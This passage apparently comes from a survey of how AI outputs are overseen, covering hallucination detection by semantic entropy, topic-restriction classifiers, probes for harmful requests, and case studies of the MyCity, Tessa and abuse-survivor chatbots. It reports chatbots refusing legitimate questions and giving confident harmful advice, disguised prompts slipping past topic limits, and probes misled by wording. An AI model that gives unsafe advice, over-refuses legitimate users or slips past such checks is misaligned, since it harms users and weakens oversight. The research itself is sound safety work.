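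Training a model to follow instructions and satisfy users can also reduce the variety of its answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed around popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers from a model with this training fell into a single group. The entropy is always 0 for these questions, so the AUROC on them is 0.5. In a separate comparison using Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% before this training to 28.5% after it.

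TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular myths, is an especially hard case for this method. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on it persisted when the prompt changed, while errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, were much more often random. Comparing answers may therefore work better for obscure medical facts than for popular myths.

Samples can also agree by chance. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that this answer won't appear in ten samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects the entropy for groups that a small sample has probably missed. It also found that an estimate of the number of distinct meanings matched many of the more complicated scores at flagging wrong answers.

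*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". That is reasonable if the gate only holds back high-entropy answers. A gate that approved every low-entropy answer would approve aspirin for 12-year-olds if the model recommended it every time.

### Hallucinations built on familiar associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why some errors repeat. A model that has learned almost nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may say she was born in Portland, which is little more than a guess. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. If the model says he was born in Chicago, it has probably drawn on a real association, because many texts mention Obama and Chicago together.

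Cheang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

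They then sampled five answers per prompt and scored how well the answers agreed. The score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations but only about 0.62 on associated ones. A strong association tends to produce the same answer each time, whether or not that answer fits the question.

Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity showed a similar pattern. The best had AUROCs of 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral on unassociated hallucinations, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

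An overall AUROC can hide this difference because it averages the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so the agreement score's AUROC for all errors together would be about 0.80. But that figure would change with the mix of errors, which depends on what people ask. With popularity measured by Wikipedia page views, associated hallucinations made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular ones. People presumably ask chatbots about popular subjects more often, so the method would be weaker in ordinary use than on a test full of obscure names.

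The line between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, since reliance on the subject's name is a matter of degree. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the prompts asked only for names and dates. Still, the gap in AUROC was almost the same in both models.

### How much understanding the grouping needs

Semantic entropy finds errors without access to the truth, but it needs a model that can detect when two claims conflict. All ten answers about aspirin have the same subject, so a subject classifier would put the answers that give 16 in the same group as those that give 12.

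Telling whether two answers agree takes much less knowledge than judging whether they are correct. One model that Farquhar and colleagues tested sometimes gave the protein KRAS G12C as the target of the drug sotorasib, which is correct, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D. Someone who knew no biochemistry could see that these answers differ without knowing which to believe. The method is still a form of placement, because the score is the same whichever answer is true, but the groups depend on what the answers mean.

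Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa, a model much smaller than the ones it was checking. Compared with their hand labels for 300 generated answers, its decisions about which answers were equivalent were 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this step. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (November 2026) still groups answers with DeBERTa, as Kuhn and colleagues did.

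Even a good entailment model can group answers badly, because the right groups depend on the purpose of the question. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in different groups because the full date entails the year but not vice versa. The entropy was therefore high, although the answers agree for most purposes.

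Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that this kind of mistake is common. They gave entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average score was 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement. Across 18 combinations of models and question sets, some about images, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.610. This is far below the 0.790 from 2024, perhaps partly because the entailment model was weaker, though the answering models and questions were also different.

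### Grouping by embeddings

Comparing embeddings would be faster, but it tends to produce the opposite mistake, grouping answers that contradict each other. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example by replacing Paris with Madrid. The average cosine similarity between the original and altered answers was 0.91. With a grouping threshold of 0.9, many contradictory answers would end up in the same group, and the entropy would be too low.

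Yet a score based on ordinary embeddings reached an average AUROC of 0.679, higher than semantic entropy's 0.610. It measured how varied the whole set of similarities was, without a threshold, so even small differences between answers could count. A similar score based on entailment probabilities reached 0.682, so most of the advantage over semantic entropy seems to come from not dividing answers strictly into groups.

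Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, still grouped the answers, but used embeddings instead of entailment. They warn that this substitution alone is not enough, so their program also attaches the question to each answer, tries different numbers of groups, and rejects any division in which a group is too loose. It had the best AUROC or tied for it in 15 of 20 combinations of models and question sets, though many of its leads were small compared with the margins of error.

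The limit on looseness had to be very tight. On average, the chosen limits for the four models ranged from a distance of 0.11 to 0.23 between an answer and the centre of its group. For embeddings of length 1, distance and cosine are related by:

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

These distances correspond to cosines of about 0.994 and 0.974, so answers often had to go in different groups even if their positions differed only slightly. The best limit varied by model and question set, and Raveendran and colleagues chose it using answers already marked right or wrong. The method therefore loses one of the main advantages of semantic entropy, which needs no marked answers. They tested it only on short answers from older models. On arithmetic problems, where two answers may differ by a single digit, it came first for only one of the four models.

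Hoche and colleagues instead trained an embedding model for the task. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model mark them right or wrong. Training then moved correct answers to the same question closer together and incorrect ones away from them. With the new embeddings, the average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.679 to 0.759 for the score without groups. Comparing a question's 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds with embeddings and more than a second with entailment.

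Although the training used marks for correctness, the embedding model learned to recognise when two answers give the same fact. It also groups identical false answers together. A method of this kind needs that, but as a result, better grouping cannot reveal an error that the answering model repeats every time.

### Adding other models

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty scores for language models, including semantic entropy, are forms of clustering that measure consistency rather than correctness. They consider the objection that a score should report the model's confidence, so a confident wrong answer is the model's fault, and reply that such a score is of little use as a safeguard. This is a good reason not to treat low entropy as approval, but high entropy remains just as useful as a warning.

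They also found that different scores flag different questions. For one model and one question set, they compared the 10% of questions that each score rated most uncertain. If each score flagged 100 questions out of 1,000, the overlap they report between semantic entropy and asking the model about its own answer would be about 15 questions, compared with 10 by chance. To address such differences, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combine several scores in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, while keeping the false positive rate below a chosen limit. The combined detector performed more evenly across models and question sets than any single score. But all the scores came from one model's answers, so the detector would probably still miss an error that the model always repeats.

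Answers from other models add new information. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently, according to Tan and colleagues. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used such differences to build a second score:

cross-model disagreement = similarity among the model's own answers − similarity between its answers and other models' answers

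If a model's answers have an average similarity of 1.0 to one another and 0.6 to those of other models, the disagreement score is the difference, 0.4. Among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers agreed most, this score was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Adding it to the usual measure of inconsistency improved detection of wrong answers across ten tasks, with the total number of samples kept at ten, two from each of five models. The addition helped most with questions that have a single correct answer.

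Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though Hamidieh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on factual questions. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may share more or fewer of their mistakes. When several models have learned the same misconception from similar training data, their answers will agree, and the combined score will be low for all of them.

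## Public chatbots that stayed on their subject and gave harmful advice

A system can compare an answer with a source, or with other answers, only after a model has written it. The operator of a public chatbot can also act earlier, by limiting which questions the chatbot answers. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to do homework, and a clinic doesn't want its booking assistant to diagnose patients. Enforcing such a limit is a form of placement, because the system has to decide whether a question belongs to the permitted subject.

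The best systems are good at recognizing questions that are plainly off the subject, but a chatbot can stay on its subject and still give harmful advice. New York City's business chatbot told employers that they could take their workers' tips, and a chatbot for preventing eating disorders gave a user advice on losing weight.

### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

The simplest way to keep a chatbot on its subject is to tell the model what it may discuss. Operators do this in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message. A travel company's prompt might list the permitted tasks, such as booking flights, and include a standard reply for all other requests.

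Models don't always follow instructions to stay on a subject, but training can make them more reliable. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, banking and travel. For each conversation, a language model also wrote five "distractors", user messages meant to draw the chatbot off its subject. After booking a flight, for example, the user might ask how to get a pilot's licence. The researchers then trained a 43-billion-parameter model to answer every distractor with a fixed refusal.

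They tested it on banking conversations, which they had left out of the training. Two versions of the trained model turned away at least 98% of the machine-written distractors, while OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, without this training, turned away about 73%. Experts then wrote harder distractors for 20 of the conversations. GPT-4-Turbo turned away 53% of these, and the trained models turned away between 75% and 95%.

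The human-written distractors tended to be closer to what the chatbot had just said. A question about the best beaches near Miami seems natural after a user books a flight there, but it is outside a booking assistant's job. The model that caught 95% of the human-written distractors also refused about 3% of legitimate messages. Since most messages were legitimate, these mistakes made up about a fifth of its refusals.

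A program scored the models by searching their replies for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". If a user asked about a bank's fees and the chatbot gave the wrong amount, the reply would still count as a success because the chatbot had correctly chosen to answer.

A separate classifier can also screen questions before they reach the chatbot. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) describe one from Singapore's Government Technology Agency in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. It takes the system prompt and the user's question and estimates the probability that the question is off-topic. A new chatbot has no past user questions to train the classifier on, so they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and questions, and used some of them for training and testing.

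One version of the classifier caught 99% of the off-topic questions in the test and another caught 95%. In both, about 1% of flags were wrong. GPT-4o, when instructed to refuse off-topic questions, caught 97%, and about 6% of its refusals were wrong. A threshold on the cosine similarity between the system prompt and the question caught only 42%. The choice of threshold partly explains the low figure, since cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.89, but both trained classifiers reached 0.99. One of them also started from embeddings, though from a different model, so embeddings can work well for this task when the comparison is trained.

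The test questions were artificial, and real users' questions may be harder to classify. More importantly for oversight, the classifier never receives the chatbot's answer, so it would give a tax question the same score whether the chatbot answered it correctly or not.

### How often models answer questions they should refuse

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether instructions can keep a chatbot on its subject. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that books medical appointments. They gave each assistant 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 general-knowledge questions it should refuse, all in three languages.

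They also had a language model disguise the general-knowledge questions as relevant ones. In one example, the booking assistant refuses to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction, but answers 17/2 when the same question is worded as a request to classify "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

According to the paper's introduction, models miss about 12% of plain off-topic questions. That figure is the average in English for three large open models (Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3). Across the 12 open models in the main comparison, the average is about 30%, and individual models range from under 1% to about 75%. The leading closed models of 2025 did much better:

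| Model | On-subject questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Much of the weakness is easy to repair. When Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling Llama-3.3 to focus on its system prompt, the model refused 98% of plain off-topic questions and 85% of disguised ones, and still accepted 98% of questions on its subject.

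They combined the results into one score. If A is the percentage of on-subject questions that a model accepts, and R is the percentage of off-topic questions that it refuses (the average of plain and disguised ones), then:

score = (2 × A × R) / (A + R)

For GPT-5, R is (98.38 + 63.35)/2 = 80.87. With A at 99.05, the score is about 89.

Neither A nor R depends on how a chatbot answers the questions it accepts. A chatbot would score 100 if it accepted every question on its subject and refused all others, even if it answered every accepted question wrongly. Lei and colleagues reasonably argue that a model that can't recognise an obviously irrelevant question shouldn't be trusted with complicated policies, but the ability to recognise one is little evidence that the model knows its own subject.

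### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners with the city's rules. It used Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

At a panel in March 2024, the city's commissioner for small business services, Kevin Kim, praised the chatbot and mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong information about bereavement refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. A topic restriction would not have stopped the Air Canada chatbot's answer, because refunds are within an airline's subject, yet Lei and colleagues cite the case to explain why chatbots should keep to their permitted subject.

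On 29 March 2024, The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, published the results of their tests. The chatbot had told them that businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. According to Quartz, the chatbot said of housing vouchers, "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." The city's own website said this kind of discrimination had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

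The right answer on vouchers was therefore available on a city web page, although the reports don't show whether the chatbot's search found it. If it did, comparing the chatbot's answer with the page might have revealed the contradiction. The reports also don't describe any filter on the chatbot's answers, so there is no evidence that they passed a similarity check.

A city spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, and that people should use it only for "business-related content". The claim about accuracy could well be true, because the reporters were looking for mistakes and didn't publish an error rate. But the restriction to business content doesn't excuse the mistakes they found about tips, cash and tenants, because employers, shopkeepers and landlords would ask about these subjects as part of their business.

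The following week, Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

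The city also changed the warnings on the page. It had earlier warned that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new text, it described the chatbot as a beta product, asked users to check the answers against the links provided, and told them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could.

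A warning like this leaves the user to judge the content. Some users will follow the links. But people ask such questions because they don't know the rule, and a confident answer gives them little reason to check it.

A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and it said no. Reporters then asked the same question twice, in the same words, and got two very different answers. Comparing repeated answers might have revealed a problem, though the reporters suspected that the city was changing the chatbot at the time.

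The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers and also appeared to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would take. By early 2026, its page carried the instruction "ask an NYC government question only". A narrower limit can reduce harm if it excludes the questions a chatbot answers badly, but someone first has to find out which questions those are.

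In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

### Tessa and ordinary dieting advice

MyCity's answers about tips and cash were wrong for every business in New York, but many people could have safely followed the advice given by Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built Tessa, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. A company called Cass operated the chatbot for free. In spring 2023, NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa as a resource.

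Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot that May. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts that she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

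The advice resembled what Maxwell had heard when she was put on Weight Watchers at age ten. She said it might sound harmless to most people, but that focusing on losing weight "really fuels the eating disorder". She sent NEDA screenshots, and less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, the charity announced it had taken Tessa down.

The designers, the operator and the charity disagree about how this happened. Fitzsimmons-Craft says the chatbot her team tested could only choose from a limited set of prewritten replies. The team chose this design because it thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders.

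Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, says the company upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. This allowed Tessa to produce sentences that nobody had written in advance. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says nobody told the charity about the change and it would not have approved it. She also says the experts who designed Tessa would never have put such weight-loss advice in a script.

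Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, took screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. NEDA passed the screenshots on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says the text came from a script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it and it wasn't in the original program.

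People have already reviewed every reply a scripted chatbot can give with its audience in mind, so the chatbot only needs to match each question to a suitable reply. Classifying where an output falls can be enough to oversee such a system. But once Tessa could write new sentences, it could stay on the subject of eating and still give advice that no expert had reviewed.

However, the safety of scripted replies depends on how well they are reviewed. If Rauws is right about the snacks, unsuitable advice got into them too. Ostroff argued that where the text came from makes no difference to the reader.

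Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that chatbots have become better at responding to suicidal thoughts but still struggle with most other mental health conditions.

### Harm that depends on the reader

Whether "Give him aspirin" is bad advice depends on the patient. Similarly, Tessa's dieting advice was dangerous for people with eating disorders but harmless for most other adults. Neither a classifier nor a nutrition expert could tell from the text alone which kind of reader would receive it.

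A service's audience provides some information about how likely its advice is to do harm. Suppose that 2% of visitors to a general fitness website have an eating disorder, compared with 60% of users of an eating-disorder charity's chatbot. If a piece of advice harms these people and no one else, the same text, with the same embedding, is 30 times as likely to harm a random user of the chatbot as a random visitor to the website.

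An operator who knows the audience can therefore write a better rule. NEDA's policy was already against this kind of weight-loss content, and a classifier could probably have caught much of it. But people had to understand eating disorders to write that policy. A rule against the whole subject of weight would also block a good answer to someone who wants to stop weighing herself five times a day. To allow that answer and block Tessa's, the system must judge from what a text says whether it encourages weight loss.

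### Advice for survivors of technology-facilitated abuse

Computer security has a similar problem when the attacker is a partner or former partner. Technology-facilitated abuse means using devices, accounts or apps to monitor, harass or control someone. Changing the password is normally good advice after an account is broken into. But if an abusive husband has been reading his wife's email, he will learn that she knows when the old password stops working, and he may become violent or delete the evidence.

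Researchers at New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested how well chatbots handle such questions (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*). They started with 431 questions taken or adapted from published research, then used embeddings to find similar ones on Reddit and Quora, which brought the total to 1,183. They checked these by hand and kept the 385 that were about abuse by an intimate partner and asked for technical help.

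They chose 193 questions from these, covering 17 types of abuse, such as tracking and impersonation. They put the questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots for survivors of partner violence. Survivors appeared to have asked 139 of the questions. Experts rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139 and each of the other chatbots' answers to a sample of 43, which made 268 answers in total. They checked the facts against sources such as domestic violence organisations and official product documentation.

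The experts found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The share they rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. These figures come from the paper's results section. Its introduction gives 81% for answers that were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% for answers that left out critical safety warnings.

Some of the advice was ineffective. Chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times as protection against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment. A VPN doesn't remove spyware already on a phone. The most common safety faults were failing to warn survivors to avoid alerting the abuser while collecting evidence (88 times) and failing to warn that making changes could escalate the abuse (80 times).

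The prompt for GPT-4o stated that the user was a victim of partner abuse and wanted solutions that put safety first, but the model's advice often failed to account for what this implied. Missing information about the user therefore can't fully explain these omissions. Still, the test allowed only one question and one answer. For any opening questions from Ruth or Aimee, the researchers supplied answers in advance or told the chatbot to skip them. A longer conversation might have brought out details such as who owned the phone.

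Ruth and Aimee, which cover only partner violence and use Claude and GPT models respectively, did no better than the general-purpose chatbots. Small differences between the four are hard to interpret because the sample sizes differed, but there is no sign that limiting a chatbot to partner violence made its advice safer.

Survivors' reactions predicted the experts' verdicts poorly. In a survey, 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse each rated five answers. They were most confident about following Aimee's advice, though Aimee had the highest share of unsafe answers. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and answers with faults, but only 22 answers in that comparison were perfect. Many participants recognised the danger of retaliation, which came up 72 times in their comments. One pointed out that getting her own phone plan could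 start an argument with the spouse who paid the bills.

NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, the research group's website, proposes testing such advice by asking, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" To answer, an overseer may need to know who controls the device or account and whether a change to it could provoke retaliation or destroy evidence.

A second study, *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026), measured relevance and danger separately. In September 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two survivor-support chatbots, Ruth and HopeChat, 50 questions from a Reddit forum about stalking. HopeChat gave relevant answers to 72% of the questions, and the other four to between 88% and 96%. Yet 19.6% of all 250 answers contained damaging guidance, meaning advice that might increase the danger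 or destroy evidence. For example, Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth recommended unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover messages, without considering the risk of renewed contact.

These percentages imply that at least 15 of the 49 answers with damaging guidance were relevant. HopeChat gave 14 irrelevant answers and the other four chatbots gave at most 20 between them, so no more than 34 of the damaging answers could have been irrelevant. The real number of relevant, damaging answers is probably much higher than 15. The minimum is approximate because the relevance labels came mostly from language models, which agreed with human labels 90% of the time.

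The chatbots' rate of harmful advice, 19.6%, was not clearly worse than that of a Google search. Of the relevant web pages that Google returned for the same questions, 17.3% contained harmful advice. The chatbots' rate is not comparable with the NYU study's 54% to 74%, because the two studies used different questions, models and definitions. All the models in both studies now have more capable successors, which may do better.

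Tabassum and colleagues suggest that chatbots should separate low-risk steps from those that an abuser might notice or that a survivor can't undo. Before recommending that a survivor reset a phone or remove a tracker, a chatbot should explain what might happen and ask her to consider preserving evidence. This would make advice safer even when the chatbot knows little about her.

### What confinement does prevent

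Topic restriction can still prevent a lot of harm. A chatbot for healthcare policy doesn't need to write software or give legal advice, and its operator has probably never tested whether it does either safely. Refusing such requests prevents errors on those subjects without anyone having to judge the answers.

Checking for relevance also blocks many malicious requests. Chua and colleagues paired random system prompts with harmful prompts from three collections compiled by other researchers, and their embedding-based classifier flagged 99%, 97% and 86% of them. They had trained it only to recognise irrelevance, but a request for help with a crime is usually irrelevant to a chatbot about, say, healthcare policy. Other classifiers look for dangerous subjects directly, whatever the chatbot is for.

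The method is weaker when a harmful request fits the chatbot's subject. Prakash and colleagues also tested questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as which spyware works on a particular iPhone. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these, though the sample apparently included only six. Spyware is a proper subject for a chatbot that advises survivors, so checking the subject can't distinguish a person who wants to remove it from one who wants to install it.

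A simple calculation shows how much a topic restriction can achieve:

harmful answers = (on-subject questions × their harm rate) + (off-subject questions × share let through × their harm rate)

Suppose a chatbot receives 9,000 questions on its subject and gives harmful answers to 2% of them, or 180. It also receives 1,000 questions off its subject and would give harmful answers to 10% of those, or 100. A classifier that stops 95% of the off-subject questions would reduce the total number of harmful answers from 280 to 185. A perfect classifier would reduce it to 180, and any further reduction would have to come from better answers on the subject.

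Confining a chatbot to a narrow subject can also help with errors within that subject, because it makes the chatbot easier to test. A city can have lawyers write a few hundred questions about business rules, with the correct answers, and rerun them whenever it changes its chatbot. Nobody could do this for every subject people might raise. The Markup and THE CITY used this kind of question to find MyCity's errors after the city had released the chatbot.

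Strict limits can also leave people without help. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had the best overall score of the open models in Lei and colleagues' main comparison, but it refused 27% of the English questions that it should have answered. HopeChat declined questions about stalking and harassment that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence, so it could turn away a woman whose stalker was a former partner if she didn't mention the abuse explicitly.

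## Probes that look for harmful requests inside a model

Like a subject check, a filter that blocks particular words can't distinguish someone who wants to remove spyware from someone who wants to install it, because both will write "spyware". Some developers therefore use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. They reason that a model able to answer both requests must represent the difference between them somewhere, and that a probe could detect it.

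Probes detect harmful requests almost perfectly when prompts resemble their training data, but often do poorly on other prompts. Much of this weakness seems to come from the training data. The probes AI companies built for their own products do better, but they still flag some legitimate questions about dangerous subjects.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's activation. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation of a request's last token can depend on the whole request.

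To train a probe, researchers collect prompts that people or programs have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations. The model itself doesn't change. Training then finds a weight for each number in the activation, so that a weighted sum tends to be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are their weights, and b is a constant. The probe flags a prompt if its score passes a threshold.

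A probe adds very little computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe that uses every layer needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096, or 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

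A probe might do better than a word filter because it can use context. "Kill" means different things in "How can I kill a Python process?" (a running computer program) and "How can I kill a person?" A model that answers the first and refuses the second must process them differently, and its activations should reflect this. A probe still classifies a request by where its activations fall, but the model has processed the whole request to produce them. What the probe detects depends on its training examples, and it may learn any consistent difference between the harmful and harmless ones.

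### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what probes learn. They trained probes on the last token's activation in the final layer of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

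They then trained probes on harmless instructions from a collection called Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two other collections, and tested them on collections the probes had never encountered. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful prompts, and Dolly contains harmless ones. The ranges cover the seven models:

| Harmful prompts used in training | AdvBench prompts caught | HarmBench prompts caught | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged |
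|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12–43% | 11–31% | 12–21% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.4–15% | 0–8% | 5–11% |

The main failure here is that probes miss harmful requests. One probe, trained with ForbiddenQuestions on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 1% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench. A probe that had learned nothing would have flagged all three at about the same rate, so this one had learned something misleading. It may well have learned to detect questions. That would separate ForbiddenQuestions, which consists of questions, from Alpaca, which consists mostly of commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy." But it would miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose harmful prompts are also mostly commands.

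### Word counts and "make a bread"

Wang and colleagues next trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. It estimates how much more often each one occurs in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, then multiplies these ratios. If one word in a prompt is 20 times as common in harmful prompts and another is half as common, together they multiply the odds that the prompt is harmful by 20 × 0.5 = 10. On familiar collections, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%.

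The result shows that the collections differ so much in vocabulary that high accuracy on them proves little. The probes weren't necessarily counting words too, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

A more direct test kept the form of the harmful prompts but changed their meaning. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words with harmless ones, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had caught nearly all the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites.

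Wang and colleagues report falls in accuracy on both the unfamiliar collections and the rewrites, but the errors are opposite. Low accuracy on AdvBench means that a probe missed harmful prompts, while low accuracy on the rewrites means that it raised false alarms. They also write in a caption that probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", but the table above it shows accuracies of 8% to 37%.

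GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their new meaning but changing the sentence structure. The share that the probes flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. Wording therefore had a large effect on the verdict even though every version was harmless. Sentence structure may not be the only cause. The instructions for the first rewrite called for words that looked or sounded like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money", so rephrasing probably also turned some very odd sentences into normal English.

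Single words also affected the probes. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words (for example, a question about how to kill a Python process), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, so they could recognise the harm that the probes had missed. These four collections contain neither the bread-style rewrites nor XSTest's safe questions, so we can't tell whether the models would have avoided the probes' false alarms.

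### An older problem in hate-speech detection

Detectors of abusive language had similar faults years earlier. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues described a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Words for some minority groups were much more common in the toxic training comments than in the non-toxic ones. Adding harmless text that contained those words reduced the problem.

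*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tested hate speech detectors on 29 kinds of short post. Some detectors flagged posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and missed hateful posts that contained no slurs. Röttger later led the work on XSTest, which applies the same idea to chatbots. Researchers in 2026 still use XSTest to evaluate probes, and some now use it to train them.

### How training data can cause both errors

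Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in form as well as harmfulness, and a probe could use either difference to tell them apart.

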